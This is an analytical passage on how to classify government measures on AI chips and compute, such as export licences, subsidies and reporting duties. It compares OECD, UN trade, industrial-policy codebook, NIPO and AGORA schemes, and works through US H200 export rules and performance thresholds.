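The consultation text added a policy theme, strategic autonomy and the promotion of critical technologies. Science policy had been moving in that direction for some time. The OECD's *Reconfiguring scientific co-operation in a changing geopolitical environment* describes governments paying more attention to security and trying to strengthen their own research and technology. Under the guidance for the new theme, officials should consider changes in law that support it, such as export controls, intellectual property protection and standards development.

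Two of those examples, intellectual property and standards, have a matching type in the instrument list, but export controls do not. An official who followed the guidance and reported a chip licensing rule under the new theme would find no suitable answer to the next question, on instruments.

The closest policy type is science and technology regulation, which the OECD defines as rules made by a public authority "on the development or use of new technologies". This definition fits export controls only loosely, because they mainly concern the transfer of technology. It fits the data-centre control somewhat better than the five-country requirement, because the data-centre control depends on who uses the chips. Choosing this type also groups chip licensing with bioethics law and data protection, so anyone who later counts entries of that type could not separate out the export controls. Filtering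 by the strategic autonomy theme would help a little, but that theme can also include other kinds of regulation.

The survey's responses suggest that export controls can be part of science policy, which makes their absence harder to justify. In the OECD's published governance results, Brazil reports that its science ministry controls exports of sensitive goods and services.

The consultation text was a proposal, so the final survey is the better authority where the two differ. They differ in at least one question, since the proposal had 53 core questions and the final version had 54. The written commentary on the governance results names four instrument types: strategies, policy intelligence, coordination bodies and project grants for public research. All four are on the consultation list, though the examples given for policy intelligence differ slightly. This agreement is reassuring, but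 it covers only four of the 28 types and doesn't rule out an addition elsewhere in the list.

The new theme is harder to trace. The commentary ranks five governance themes by number of initiatives, and strategic autonomy is not among them. But the European Commission's *Releasing new STI policy evidence* announced the launch of the data and presented strategic autonomy and critical technologies as a subject the data could help with. Anyone coding from this scheme should take the labels from the downloadable 2025 data and use the consultation text to interpret them.

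If the data still have no type for export controls, the coder can reasonably either use science and technology regulation with a local sub-code for export controls, or enter "no suitable category". The latter should be a real code, because an empty cell could also mean that the coder forgot to fill it in.

### The UN classification of trade measures

Trade economists already have categories for export restrictions. The United Nations classification of non-tariff measures covers government measures, other than ordinary customs duties, that affect trade in goods. Specialists call it MAST, after the Multi-Agency Support Team that drew it up. It has sixteen chapters, lettered A to P. Most cover measures by importing countries, such as technical standards, quantity limits and price controls. Chapter L covers subsidies, and Chapter P covers export measures, including licences, quotas and bans.

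The trade-policy scheme makes chip export licences and factory subsidies easy to place. Because it considers only how a measure changes the flow of goods, the coder doesn't need to decide whether a government acted for security, jobs or prestige. As a result, chapter P includes both a licence meant to keep AI chips from a rival's army and one meant to keep wheat at home during a bad harvest. It also includes support for exports, so a count by chapter would combine export promotion with export bans. Anyone studying restrictions therefore has to use a finer level of the classification.

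Global Trade Alert classifies measures by tool, using its own "intervention types", which it links to the UN chapters. Sancho (2026), in *A Refreshed Taxonomy to Monitor Non-Tariff Measures*, describes how the organisation revised these types in March 2026. It had been recording several different price measures as tariffs and putting import measures that fitted nowhere else in a large leftover category. Sancho explains that, under one label, researchers could not tell whether a country was using a minimum import price, which keeps cheap goods out, or an import price benchmark, which lets them in but corrects the declared value on which the importer pays duty.

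The revision added ten types. Six concern prices and negotiated limits on exports, such as the minimum import price and voluntary export restraints. The other four concern market access, such as rules that send imports through a particular port or require local companies to provide after-sales service. Staff examined 2,329 entries going back to November 2008 and reclassified 2,044 (nearly 88%), relying entirely on expert validation.

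That percentage isn't an error rate for the whole database, because the entries came from three broad types that the organisation had decided to split: import tariffs, export taxes and the leftover import category. Most of the old labels were too coarse rather than strictly false. Someone comparing downloads from early 2025 and April 2026 could see fewer tariff measures even though no government had removed a tariff, so a study should state its download date.

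Global Trade Alert's revision changes less for chips than its size suggests, because none of the three types it drew on covers export licences or subsidies. It is more useful as an example of how to handle an overfull category. Global Trade Alert returned to the original entries, wrote narrower definitions and recoded the whole period, so its older and newer records remain comparable. The OECD could do the same with its science and technology regulation category and split off export controls.

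Sorting by tool can also show changes that sorting by subject would miss. Global Trade Alert found that subsidies fell from 68% of Western industrial measures for green technology in 2023–2024 to 32% in 2025, while import barriers rose from under 4% to 48%. The two periods would look alike in a database that recorded only "green industrial policy". However, these figures are shares of the number of measures. Governments could have introduced as many subsidies as before if the total more than doubled, and the figures don't measure how large the subsidies were.

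The trade scheme also has gaps where an instrument does not involve the movement of goods. The EU's incident reports have no obvious chapter because they concern the behaviour of models, not shipments. The data-centre control is a borderline case. The licence for the original shipment is plainly an export measure, but a later holder may need a licence even when no chip is crossing a border. A coder can still put the whole instrument in chapter P, since it belongs to the export regulations, as long as the target field records that it also binds the holder after the sale.

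### Which scheme suits which purpose

Coding the same five measures under each scheme shows where they agree and where they come apart.

| Measure | Hood | Borrás and Edquist | OECD list | UN chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US licence for chips sent to five countries | Authority | Regulatory | Science and technology regulation (loose fit) | P, export-related measures |
| GlobalFoundries award | Treasure | Economic | Business grant, if the investment counts as innovation | L, subsidies |
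| Free research time on a state-run supercomputer | Organisation | Economic, in kind | Research and technical infrastructures | No clear place |
| EU duty to report serious incidents | Authority, used to find things out | Regulatory | Science and technology regulation | No clear place |
| G7 voluntary reporting framework | Nodality, used to find things out | Soft | Science and technology regulation | None |

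An agency comparing public spending on research computing should use the OECD list, because it distinguishes many forms of finance and often includes budgets. A trade ministry that wants to know how chip measures affect foreign suppliers and buyers is better off with the UN chapters and Global Trade Alert's finer types. A legislator asking what companies must do can find out fastest with Borrás and Edquist's division, provided the coder splits the regulatory group into duties to get permission and duties to inform. Hood's list suits studies of what a state needs to carry out its policies. The supply and demand division is worth adding for subsidies and procurement but can be left blank for controls.

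None of these schemes predicts an instrument's results. Edler and Fagerberg describe a survey of more than 700 publications on innovation instruments, which found that even instruments with the same name and design had very different outcomes in different countries.

A collection that covers every kind of chip measure will serve several of these users at once, so the coder should not have to choose only one scheme. It is better to record the tool in plain, narrow terms, such as prohibition, licence, reporting duty, tax, grant, tax relief, public provision or guidance, and then write a conversion table for each scheme. A licence always becomes "regulatory" for Borrás and Edquist, but a coder who recorded only "regulatory" would have to reread the law to find out that the tool was a licence. Some conversions need another field. The UN chapter depends on whether a licence applies to imports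 or exports, and the OECD category depends on whether a grant goes to universities or firms.

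## Choosing categories by aim or function: industrial-policy and AI-governance schemes

In *Measuring Industrial Policy*, Juhász, Lane and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should classify measures by their goals, citing cases in which governments use the same tool for different purposes. Brazil, for example, has raised import tariffs to strengthen its information technology sector, while Pakistan has raised them to increase government revenue. Ghana has restored duties on rice, wheat and cooking oil that it had dropped while food prices were rising. A scheme that sorts by tool gives all of these measures the same label, but an economist studying industrial policy would want to include only Brazil's.

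Coders have to interpret a policy's aims, so their results depend heavily on their coding rules. Juhász and colleagues have published their rules in enough detail to test them on chip measures.

### The industrial-policy codebook

Juhász and colleagues wrote their codebook for research assistants who labelled short policy descriptions from the Global Trade Alert database. A measure shows industrial-policy intention under the codebook's definition if it (i) seeks to change relative prices between sectors, or directs resources to selected activities such as exporting or research, and (ii) does so to shift the long-run composition of the economy.

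The requirement that the activities be selected excludes general support. A European Investment Bank loan for vehicle purchases by small and medium-sized firms falls outside the definition because it did not favour any particular kind of small firm. A plan to raise total employment is also excluded, but a Michigan tax incentive for well-paid jobs counts because the state was choosing which jobs to encourage. The long-run requirement excludes responses to crises. In April 2020 Japan set aside about $2 billion to help companies move production back home. Juhász and colleagues treat this as a response to the pandemic, although many people would call it industrial policy.

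Coders choose one of three labels: industrial-policy intention, other intention, or not enough information. "Other intention" requires a stated reason, such as public health or retaliation. The UK's 2019 export ban on four medicines gets this label because the government expected shortages. "Not enough information" is for descriptions that give no reason, such as the entry on the Eurasian Economic Commission's decision to drop export licensing for precious stones and metals. Coders who can't decide between the labels skip the entry, so their uncertainty isn't recorded as missing information.

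To find the aim, coders look for "the why" in the description and take it at face value. They are supposed to use as little outside knowledge as possible. A coder may know that governments often use technical standards as disguised protectionism, but should not let this affect the label for a particular standard. Coders should also ignore a measure's effects, even if it obviously changes what an economy produces.

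Juhász and colleagues exempt export promotion and research and development from the need for a stated aim. These measures always count as industrial policy because they cost money and governments have few other reasons to use them. A German-backed export loan for one Airbus aircraft qualifies, for example. Export duties and quotas do not qualify automatically, since they can raise revenue, and local-content rules usually need a stated goal too. So even this scheme sorts partly by tool. A grant for research on chip design or AI safety would count as industrial policy without a stated aim.

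Juhász and colleagues don't always follow their own rules in their worked examples. They label France's 2011 extension of minimum book prices to e-books as industrial policy because the database entry describes it as discriminating against foreign firms in practice. But their rules exclude effects, and discrimination in practice is an effect. The description also came from Global Trade Alert's staff rather than the French government, so taking a description "at face value" can mean trusting whoever summarised the policy.

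### National security and mixed aims

Under the codebook, national security alone is not an industrial-policy aim. In 2018 a French decree extended foreign-investment screening to AI, semiconductors, robotics and several other sectors, citing public order, public security and national defence. The decree could easily have changed who owned and financed French chip companies, but its label is "other intention". A chip export control justified only by security would get the same label.

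If a measure has both an industrial-policy aim and another aim, it counts as industrial policy. This rule is simple to apply, but one sentence about strengthening domestic chipmakers is enough to move a security measure into the industrial-policy category, however much of its text is about security. The label also doesn't record the other aims, so a user who downloads only the labels can't tell a purely commercial subsidy from one that also had a military purpose.

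Mixed aims are common enough to matter when classifying policies by aim. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development's *An introduction to industrial policy* describes the typical industrial policy as having several objectives. Kóczán, Marino and Plekhanov (2025) coded the stated objectives of more than 31,000 policies in 150 economies and found that combining objectives had become more common, and that the combined objectives were often hard to reconcile.

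*The United States as an Active Industrial Policy Nation* (Wei, 2025) shows that classification depends heavily on whether coders may record more than one aim. Wei and two co-authors used ChatGPT-4o to search about 18,000 US laws and presidential orders from 1973 to 2022, and found 312 that met a strict definition of industrial policy. They recorded every objective in each document and picked a primary one.

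| Objective | Share of documents that include it | Share with it as the primary objective |
|---|---|---|
| National security | 57.5% | 43.5% |
| Domestic competitiveness | 77.6% | 40.9% |
| Climate change and environment | 31.3% | 10.2% |
| Other | 21.1% | 5.4% |

Competitiveness leads by 20 percentage points when every aim counts, but security is slightly ahead when each document can have only one. Neither ranking is wrong, but which aim appears most common in a database would depend on whether it has one field for aim or several.

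The table also shows that definitions of industrial policy differ. About 22% of the documents don't mention competitiveness, yet Wei counts them as industrial policy. Wei's filters require a document to name an industry, use a lever such as a subsidy or tariff with a non-negligible impact, and apply broadly rather than to particular firms or regions, but they don't require any particular aim. The codebook of Juhász and colleagues would exclude any of those documents that cited national security as their only aim. It would include the GlobalFoundries award, which aims to expand domestic manufacturing, but Wei's filters would exclude the award because it supports a single firm.

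### What changes when goals replace tools

Juhász and colleagues applied their definition to 47,283 national measures from 2010 to 2022. Research assistants labelled 2,932 of them by hand. Each measure received the label that the majority chose, and Juhász settled 101 ties. The team used these labels to train BERT, an early language model suited to sorting text rather than writing it, and held back 440 labelled descriptions to test the model.

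BERT chose the same label as the annotators for 94% of the test descriptions, 35 percentage points more than a model that always answered "not enough information" would have scored. Juhász and colleagues also trained simpler models to test whether they could predict a policy's goal from its tool alone, using the UN chapters for trade measures to classify the tools. The counts below are calculated from the precision and recall they report.

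| Information given to the model | Industrial policies found, out of 104 | Other measures mislabelled as industrial policy |
|---|---|---|
| UN chapter only | 71 | 24 |
| Words in the description | 91 | 14 |
| Words and UN chapter | 91 | 16 |
| Full description, with word order (BERT) | 95 | 9 |

Given only the policy tool, the model missed almost a third of the industrial policies. Adding the tool to the description's text didn't improve the results. This is good evidence against using a policy's tool category as a substitute for its aim. It doesn't show that BERT can detect governments' actual aims, because the test compares its answers with labels that people assigned from the same short descriptions.

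The sanctions on Russia after its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 were a harder test, because the model's training examples stopped in 2020. According to Juhász and colleagues, the model assigned 95% of the sanctions to "other intention" or "not enough information", although the note to their chart gives a conflicting figure. The model had apparently learned to exclude most trade restrictions with a foreign-policy purpose from the industrial-policy category, as the codebook requires.

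Only about half the measures in the full database had an identifiable goal. Industrial policy made up 44% to 62% of those, depending on whether awards to single firms count, or between a fifth and a third of all measures. Among industrial policies, subsidies and export finance were close to ten times as common as import tariffs, and most tariffs had other goals. Countries in the richest fifth used five to fifteen times as many industrial policies as those in the poorest fifth.

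Sorting by goal also changed a conclusion about which industries governments support. A country has a "revealed comparative advantage" in a sector if the sector makes up a larger share of the country's exports than of world exports. In an average year, 4.3% of country-sector pairs received a new industrial policy, and a sector with such an advantage was about two percentage points more likely to receive one. This pattern was strongest in rich countries. Measures with other goals showed no such pattern there, even though governments often used the same tools for them.

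In a later revision of the paper, Juhász, Lane and Perez's main finding is that industrial policy mostly reinforces existing strengths. The traditional argument for industrial policy is that governments should protect infant industries until they can compete. A researcher who used tariffs as a stand-in for industrial policy, as many have, would miss this pattern. Classifying by aim can therefore change the answer to a research question as well as the totals.

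### Admitting measures first and recording motives afterwards

NIPO, Global Trade Alert's industrial-policy database, includes a measure only if it meaningfully changes how a government treats foreign firms relative to domestic ones. According to *Industrial Policy as Market-Shaping Competition* (Martín Espejo, 2026), either official documents must also cite a motive on NIPO's list, or the measure must affect a product or service that the database treats as strategic. Semiconductors are among those products, so a chip measure can qualify even if official documents give no motive for it.

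Global Trade Alert records a measure's motive when official documents give one. The options include competitiveness in strategic industries, national security and geopolitics, reliable supplies, the climate, and the shift to digital technology. In NIPO, national security is therefore a possible motive for industrial policy, while Juhász and colleagues treat it as a reason to put a measure in a different category. France's 2018 investment decree is "other intention" in their data but would qualify for NIPO with a security motive. Two researchers could start from the same Global Trade Alert entry, make no coding errors, and still disagree about whether France had adopted an industrial policy.

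NIPO's approach suits a trade ministry that wants to find every selective measure affecting its exporters, whatever the stated reason. It is less suitable for testing whether industrial policy works, because combining security restrictions with growth subsidies would mean judging the restrictions by their effect on growth, which they were not meant to promote.

The database began tracking new measures in 2023, so its staff had to fill in motives for earlier years. They trained RoBERTa, a language model, on the 2023 entries and used it to infer stated motives from older policy texts. Martín Espejo gives the period with inferred motives as 2009 to 2022, but Global Trade Alert's March 2026 description gives 2009 to 2020. Anyone comparing years should check which motives in their download came from a model.

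Martín Espejo reports that stated motives in China, the European Union and the United States have shifted from competitiveness and efficiency towards security, resilience and geopolitics. The shift is plausible, given the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, but some of it could come from comparing motives that a model inferred from older texts with motives that people recorded for newer ones. The model learned from the vocabulary of 2023, and officials in 2010 may have expressed the same concerns in other words. Having people code a sample of the older texts would be a good check.

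Martín Espejo counts about 1,100 selective industrial actions a year from 2009 to 2019, around 1,800 a year in 2020 and 2021, and nearly 1,900 a year from 2022 to 2024. Subsidies are the most common tool in all three economies. Export restrictions have tended to stay in force, while import barriers have been less durable.

Juhász and colleagues, using the same underlying database, found that the yearly number of industrial policies rose more than thirtyfold between 2010 and 2022, while Martín Espejo's figures show a rise of about 70%. The two series cover different countries and have different rules for including measures. For their trend, Juhász and colleagues also count only measures that Global Trade Alert logged in the year they were announced. The gap is so large that anyone who quotes a growth rate for "industrial policy" needs to say whose definition it uses.

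### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Economic schemes classify policies by the government's reason for acting. Sastry and colleagues instead organise compute governance around three capacities that governments can use compute for. Visibility is knowledge of what AI systems can do and how people use them. Allocation is influence over who gets resources, which a government can use to steer AI towards safe and beneficial uses. Enforcement is the ability to make people comply with rules about AI.

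A coder can choose a capacity by asking what the measure lets the government do that it could not do before. The EU's duty to report serious incidents gives officials information they would otherwise lack, so it counts as visibility. A programme that gives university researchers computing time changes who can run experiments, so it counts as allocation. A law that let officials cut off a data centre for running a prohibited training job would count as enforcement.

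Some measures add more than one capacity. A licence requirement for chips gives officials information through the applications, influence over who receives the chips, and a way to stop some transfers. The coder should be able to tick all three, perhaps marking the main one, because forcing a single choice would cause the same trouble as forcing a single aim.

Capacities such as visibility and allocation are distinct from both tools and aims. US exporters' reports on chip shipments and the EU's incident reports both add visibility, although their purposes differ. The GlobalFoundries subsidy shifts chipmaking capacity towards the United States, which is a kind of allocation, but it doesn't direct anybody's computing power to safer or more beneficial uses. Because "allocation" alone is too vague, the record should state what the measure allocates and to whom.

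The main advantage of this scheme is that coders can usually work from the legal duties without guessing at motives. Its weakness is that officials may be unable to deliver what a duty is supposed to achieve. Ansari's taxonomy of twenty hardware mechanisms usefully separates monitoring (detecting what people use compute for) from verification (proving that their claims of compliance are true), with enforcement as a third category. Sastry and colleagues' visibility category covers both monitoring and verification, but regulators can have one without the other. For example, they may receive a developer's figure for training compute and have no way to check it.

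Ansari's taxonomy has no category for allocation, so it can't replace the broader scheme. It also classifies technical mechanisms, some of which no government has required. A coder can still borrow the distinction by adding a yes-or-no field for whether officials can check the information they receive.

### AGORA's tags

AGORA, the archive of AI laws and standards, lets coders apply every tag that fits, so one document can be tagged with several risks, harms and tools. Arnold and colleagues group the tags into five domains and publish a sample from each.

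| Domain | What coders record | Sample tag |
|---|---|---|
| Risk factors governed | Features that make an AI system more likely to cause harm | Bias |
| Harms addressed | Consequences the document is meant to prevent | Harm to physical health or safety |
| Governance strategies | Means of dealing with AI development or use | Evaluation |
| Incentives for compliance | Rewards and penalties | Access to business opportunities |
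| Application domains addressed | Sectors where people use AI | Transportation |

Risk factors and harms are tagged separately. Poor security is a risk factor because it is a feature of the system, while the money someone loses when a criminal exploits it is a harm. A law that requires secure systems without naming the harm it is meant to prevent gets only the risk-factor tag. The largest group, governance strategies, includes disclosure, new institutions and testbeds, so it is closer to a list of tools than to a list of aims.

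AGORA had 77 tags at its launch in 2024. The median document received eight, and one received 43. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* still lists 77 tags, but *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), which used AGORA to check its own policy classifier, counted 78. The Observatory is still updating the archive and published version 1.30.0 of its *AGORA Dataset* (2026) in June. A study that uses the tags should therefore cite the version, especially if it compares results over time.

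AGORA covers only some compute measures, because it includes only documents that directly and substantively address AI and leaves out laws of general application. A reporting duty for large training runs clearly qualifies, but the GlobalFoundries award probably doesn't, because it pays for chips that data centres need but does not address AI systems. A count of subsidies in AGORA would therefore miss a lot of the public money that supports compute.

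MIT's *AI Governance Map* uses a language model to search about 1,000 AGORA documents for ten technical terms. Its "Compute Threshold" filter, which can be combined with jurisdiction and legal status, is a quick way to find candidates for one kind of compute rule. But the documents are mostly US federal proposals, and MIT warns that its model tends to overstate how much a document covers when the document contains governance language. A coder should read each match before counting it.

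AGORA's closest field to a record of policy aims is "Harms addressed", but it covers only harms from AI. None of AGORA's five domains records whether a government wanted a stronger chip industry or more secure supplies. NIPO's motives, listed above, don't include reducing harm from AI systems, so safety measures are hard to place in it.

AGORA's coders also look for aims in a different part of the text. They code only operative text and ignore explanatory preambles, where governments often state the reasons that Juhász and colleagues want coders to find. If a regulation's introduction mentions protecting the public but its provisions only require companies to file a form, coders using the face-value rule would record that aim, while AGORA's coders might not. AGORA's approach makes it harder for a government to earn a tag through rhetoric alone, but it also discards honest explanations.

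Converting between such schemes is difficult. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* could match only 29 of AGORA's 78 tags to an attribute in its own framework, even though both describe AI policy. A coder who expects to use more than one scheme should keep the relevant passages, because the tags alone won't be enough to recode documents later.

### Can coders take governments at their word?

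One objection to the face-value rule is that governments may not state their real aims. A ministry that wanted to protect its chipmakers from foreign competition could write an order that mentioned only national security, and Juhász and colleagues' coders would have to label it "other intention".

Juhász and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that researchers have to identify a policy as industrial before they can ask whether it was sincere or successful, just as trade economists record a tariff before they measure its effects. They add that counting only sincere or successful policies would bias any later study of whether industrial policy works. They also point out that their source, Global Trade Alert, leaves out speeches and other statements of intent, so the descriptions concern measures that have taken effect or are certain to.

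The most interesting argument offered for the face-value rule is that a government that wants companies to build factories has to tell them so, which gives it a reason to announce an industrial goal openly. This is convincing for subsidies but much weaker for restrictions, because an export ban doesn't depend on the enthusiasm of the companies it binds. A government may also prefer to cite security because World Trade Organization rules contain security exceptions. Martín Espejo includes export controls among the measures that rely on such flexibilities or sit at the edge of the rules. The face-value rule is thus probably more reliable for chip subsidies than for chip controls. Security claims about chips may still be true, but the wording is weaker evidence when a government benefits from using it.

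Some measures also lack the explanation needed to classify them. More than 60% of those from low- and middle-income countries fell under "not enough information", compared with as few as 20% in the richest group. Juhász and colleagues tested whether this could explain why rich countries seemed to use more industrial policy. They relabelled as industrial policy every unclear measure from the poorer groups that might have qualified, and the richest group still had more than the poorest countries. This supports their broad comparison, but the count for any one country could still be far too low.

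One alternative is to go back to the laws. Ju, Li and Wei (2026), in *The United States as an Active Industrial Policy Nation*, searched US statutes and presidential orders and found roughly four times as many industrial policies for 2008 to 2022 as Global Trade Alert had, using essentially the same definition. The choice of source can therefore matter as much as the choice of rule. But laws are still a government's own account of itself. Committee reports and debates may reveal aims that the final text leaves out, but they also record the hopes of individual legislators, and a bill can pass because its supporters want different things from it.

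A policy's design features give evidence of its aim that doesn't depend on wording. Kóczán and colleagues examined design features alongside stated objectives, and found that most industrial policies discriminate against foreigners, target particular firms and have no expiry date. Suppose a government offers grants for a "secure supply" of chips but excludes a factory that a foreign company would build inside the country. Unless officials have a specific reason to distrust that company, the exclusion suggests they also want to help domestic firms.

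These inferences can be wrong. The government may have excluded foreign companies because its legislature insisted, or because officials copied the terms of an older programme. Coders who rely on design also bring in their own views of what a sensible security policy looks like, which the face-value rule was meant to prevent. Two economists with different opinions of industrial policy might draw opposite conclusions from the same grant.

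The best compromise is to record stated and inferred aims in separate fields. The stated field should list every aim with its source document and passage, or "none stated" if none is given. The inferred field should be optional, and a coder who fills it in should name the evidence, such as a nationality condition or a committee report. For the imaginary grant, the stated aim would be security of supply and the inferred aim would be support for domestic firms, based on the exclusion. A user who distrusts the inference can then ignore it and still use the rest of the record.

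## Classifying export controls

Chip export controls are easy to classify by tool, which is nearly always a licence, but harder to classify by aim. A government that keeps chips from a rival's army usually also wants its own AI industry to stay ahead, and the text of a single rule can fit either aim.

### The parts of a chip control

US chip controls start from the Commerce Control List, which gives each controlled item a code. Most advanced AI chips fall under code 3A090, which applies above certain performance thresholds. The exporter of a listed chip needs a licence only if the chip is going to a restricted destination, end user or end use.

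A destination rule depends on the country the chip is going to. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule restored the licence requirement for an older set of country groups, including China, and added the five new countries. An end-user rule depends on who receives the chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed one such rule, the requirement for companies with Chinese headquarters or parent companies. An end-use rule, such as the data-centre control, depends on what the recipient will do with the chip.

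Officials review each licence application under one of three policies. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse the licence unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to grant it. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application with no presumption for or against approval. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the licence unless they find a specific problem.

Different policies can apply to the same chip depending on its route. The table shows how the January and November 2026 rules apply to the H200, an Nvidia data-centre chip.

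| Shipment of H200s | What triggers the licence | Review policy |
|---|---|---|
| From the United States to a user in China | Destination | Case by case with the required certifications, otherwise presumed denial |
| From a third country to a user in China | Destination | Presumed denial |
| To a Chinese-headquartered company's office in, say, Germany | End user | Presumed denial |
| To a foreign data centre that rents significant compute to Chinese-headquartered companies | End use | Case by case |

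On paper, then, a Chinese company has a better chance of receiving H200s in Shanghai than in its own German office.

The review policy needs its own field in the record. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), a legal briefing for the US Congress, notes that some lawyers regard a presumption of denial as "effectively barring" exports. But under all three policies, the exporter must apply first and ship only with permission. Recording presumed denial as a prohibition would make the January change for H200s look like a switch from one tool to another, even though the licence requirement hadn't changed. The change still mattered to exporters. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected it to bring in 100 more applications a year, because companies are more willing to apply when they have a real chance of approval.

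Licence conditions can also contain other tools. To get case-by-case review for China, an exporter must certify that total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of shipments to American customers. This cap is a quota inside a licence, so the coder should keep one record and give the quota its own tool code, as with the reporting condition in the November rule.

### What a performance threshold does

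Total processing performance (TPP), the unit of the data-centre threshold, comes from a short formula in the control list:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. A multiply-accumulate operation is the basic step in multiplying matrices. Manufacturers count each one as two operations, so the speed on the data sheet is normally 2 × MacTOPS. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. A chip with several processing units gets the sum of their scores, and if its score differs between bit lengths, the highest one counts.

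Nvidia's data sheet lists the H200's speed as 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but that figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a matrix and doubles the nominal speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security counts only operations on dense matrices, so the relevant speed is 989.5 trillion. Multiplying 989.5 by the bit length, 16, gives a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,832. The chip performs 8-bit operations twice as fast, but the bit length is half as long, so the TPP is the same.

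The main TPP threshold in 3A090 is 4,800, so the H200 far exceeds it and needs a licence for restricted destinations. The January rule offers case-by-case review only to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed within a separate limit. The H200 qualifies, and AMD's MI325X narrowly qualifies with a TPP of about 20,900. A coder who forgot to remove sparsity would calculate a TPP of 31,664 for the H200 and wrongly place it among the chips that face presumed denial.

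Companies design chips around these thresholds. Nvidia's H20, made for the Chinese market, performs 148 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368. The list's lower band starts at a TPP of 2,400, but it also includes chips between 1,600 and 2,400 if their performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) is at least 3.2. The H20's density is about 2.9, so it falls outside the band.

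In April 2025 US officials told Nvidia directly that it needed a licence to send H20 chips to China, even though the H20's total processing performance (TPP) was below the control threshold of 4,800. They later let sales go ahead, although the chip's TPP had not changed. If the government raised the threshold to 10,000, many chips would no longer be controlled, but the rest would need the same licence for the same reasons. A threshold sets an instrument's scope but doesn't determine its type. It belongs in a separate field, with its unit and date, because thresholds change more often than tools do.

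### Coding the stated aims

Coders are likely to disagree under the schemes that classify export controls by aim. In the codebook of Juhász and colleagues, a policy aimed only at security counts as "other intention", while any industrial aim makes it industrial policy. Official documents on chip controls since 2023 support different labels under these rules.

| Document | Aim given by its drafters | Label |
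|---|---|---|
| October 2023 rule | Keeping China from technology that would modernise its military | Other intention |
| January 2026 rule | Technological superiority, and the security benefits of leading in AI | Borderline |
| November 2026 rule | Stopping foreign actors from using US-based technology to threaten security and foreign policy | Other intention |
| Press release for the November rule | Preventing companies from getting around existing controls | Other intention, on a strict reading |

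The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) is the simplest case because it mentions security and military modernisation but no commercial goal.

The November rule is nearly as clear. In the rule's summary and background, the Bureau of Industry and Security lists the uses it fears, including better weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and "algorithmic theft". The agency presents algorithmic theft as a threat to the state, though the concern could also be read as protecting American companies' trade secrets. It says it exempts recommender systems because they don't pose the same security threat.

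The press release is harder to code because the Bureau of Industry and Security also included its sentence about promoting American technology worldwide. That sentence describes a general commitment of the United States, and the rule itself promotes no exports. The preceding sentence gives the rule's purpose: it "is designed to" stop companies from evading existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Coders should record only the purposes that a document attaches to the instrument. If they counted the general commitment as an aim of this rule, they would have to label the rule industrial policy, because the codebook always counts export promotion as industrial policy.

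That principle also helps prevent a more mechanical error. The press release ends with the agency's standing mission statement, which includes economic objectives and "continued U.S. strategic technology leadership". A language model that read the whole page could mistake those words for the aim of the rule, and do the same for any other release with that footer.

The January rule is harder to classify. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the change is necessary "to ensure the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI. This could mean that security is the aim and leadership only a means to it. The rule could also be read as an effort to keep the country ahead in a chosen technology, which fits the codebook's definition of directing resources to selected activities for the long run. The rule's conditions somewhat support the second reading, since they put American customers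 ahead of Chinese ones for both finished chips and foundry capacity. But the agency also justifies those conditions on security grounds.

The codebook needs a rule for cases where a text presents one aim as a means to another. The simplest rule is to list both aims and flag the record. The converted label is then "industrial policy", but a user who rejects that reading can find the case and change it.

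The security wording may not reflect all of the agency's motives. The agency's legal authority for these rules comes from the Export Control Reform Act, whose main purpose is to protect national security. The January rule was also exempt from a presidential order on deregulation because its "primary direct benefit" was security. An agency with mixed motives would therefore have good legal reasons to mention only security, though this doesn't show that the stated aim is false.

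Other schemes would treat the five-country requirement differently. Global Trade Alert's industrial-policy database, NIPO, would probably include it, because the requirement exempts American customers and applies to a strategic product, and would record security as the motive. Wei and co-authors would miss it, because they searched only laws and presidential orders, and an agency issued this rule.

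### Security measure, industrial policy or both?

The agency's position that these are security measures has prominent supporters in Congress. One is Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House China committee in 2025, when the government let Nvidia sell chips to China in return for a share of the revenue. *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026) reports Krishnamoorthi's objection that export controls "aren't bargaining chips" and that the government should not gamble with security to raise money.

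Economists are more inclined to call the controls industrial policy. Bown and Wang (2024), in *Semiconductors and Modern Industrial Policy*, list them with investment screening and merger reviews among the tools that activist governments increasingly use alongside subsidies and tariffs. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *Throwing sand in the chips*, describe trade measures as complementary instruments of industrial policy, but also write that export controls protect national security. China's commerce ministry called the US chip controls trade protectionism when it challenged them at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2022.

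In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomes the November rule on both grounds, saying that it strengthens national security laws and will help "protect America's lead in the AI race". This is a press statement, not the rule's own text, so the coder should not enter the second reason as a stated aim, though it could support an inferred one.

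Much of the disagreement depends on whose economy a policy has to change. Juhász and colleagues define industrial policy by its aim of shifting the long-run composition of the economy, which most readers would take to mean the government's own. A licence requirement meant to keep China from building a strong AI industry falls outside that definition if any benefit to American companies is incidental, but an identical requirement falls inside it if officials want to slow Chinese companies so that American ones can take their customers.

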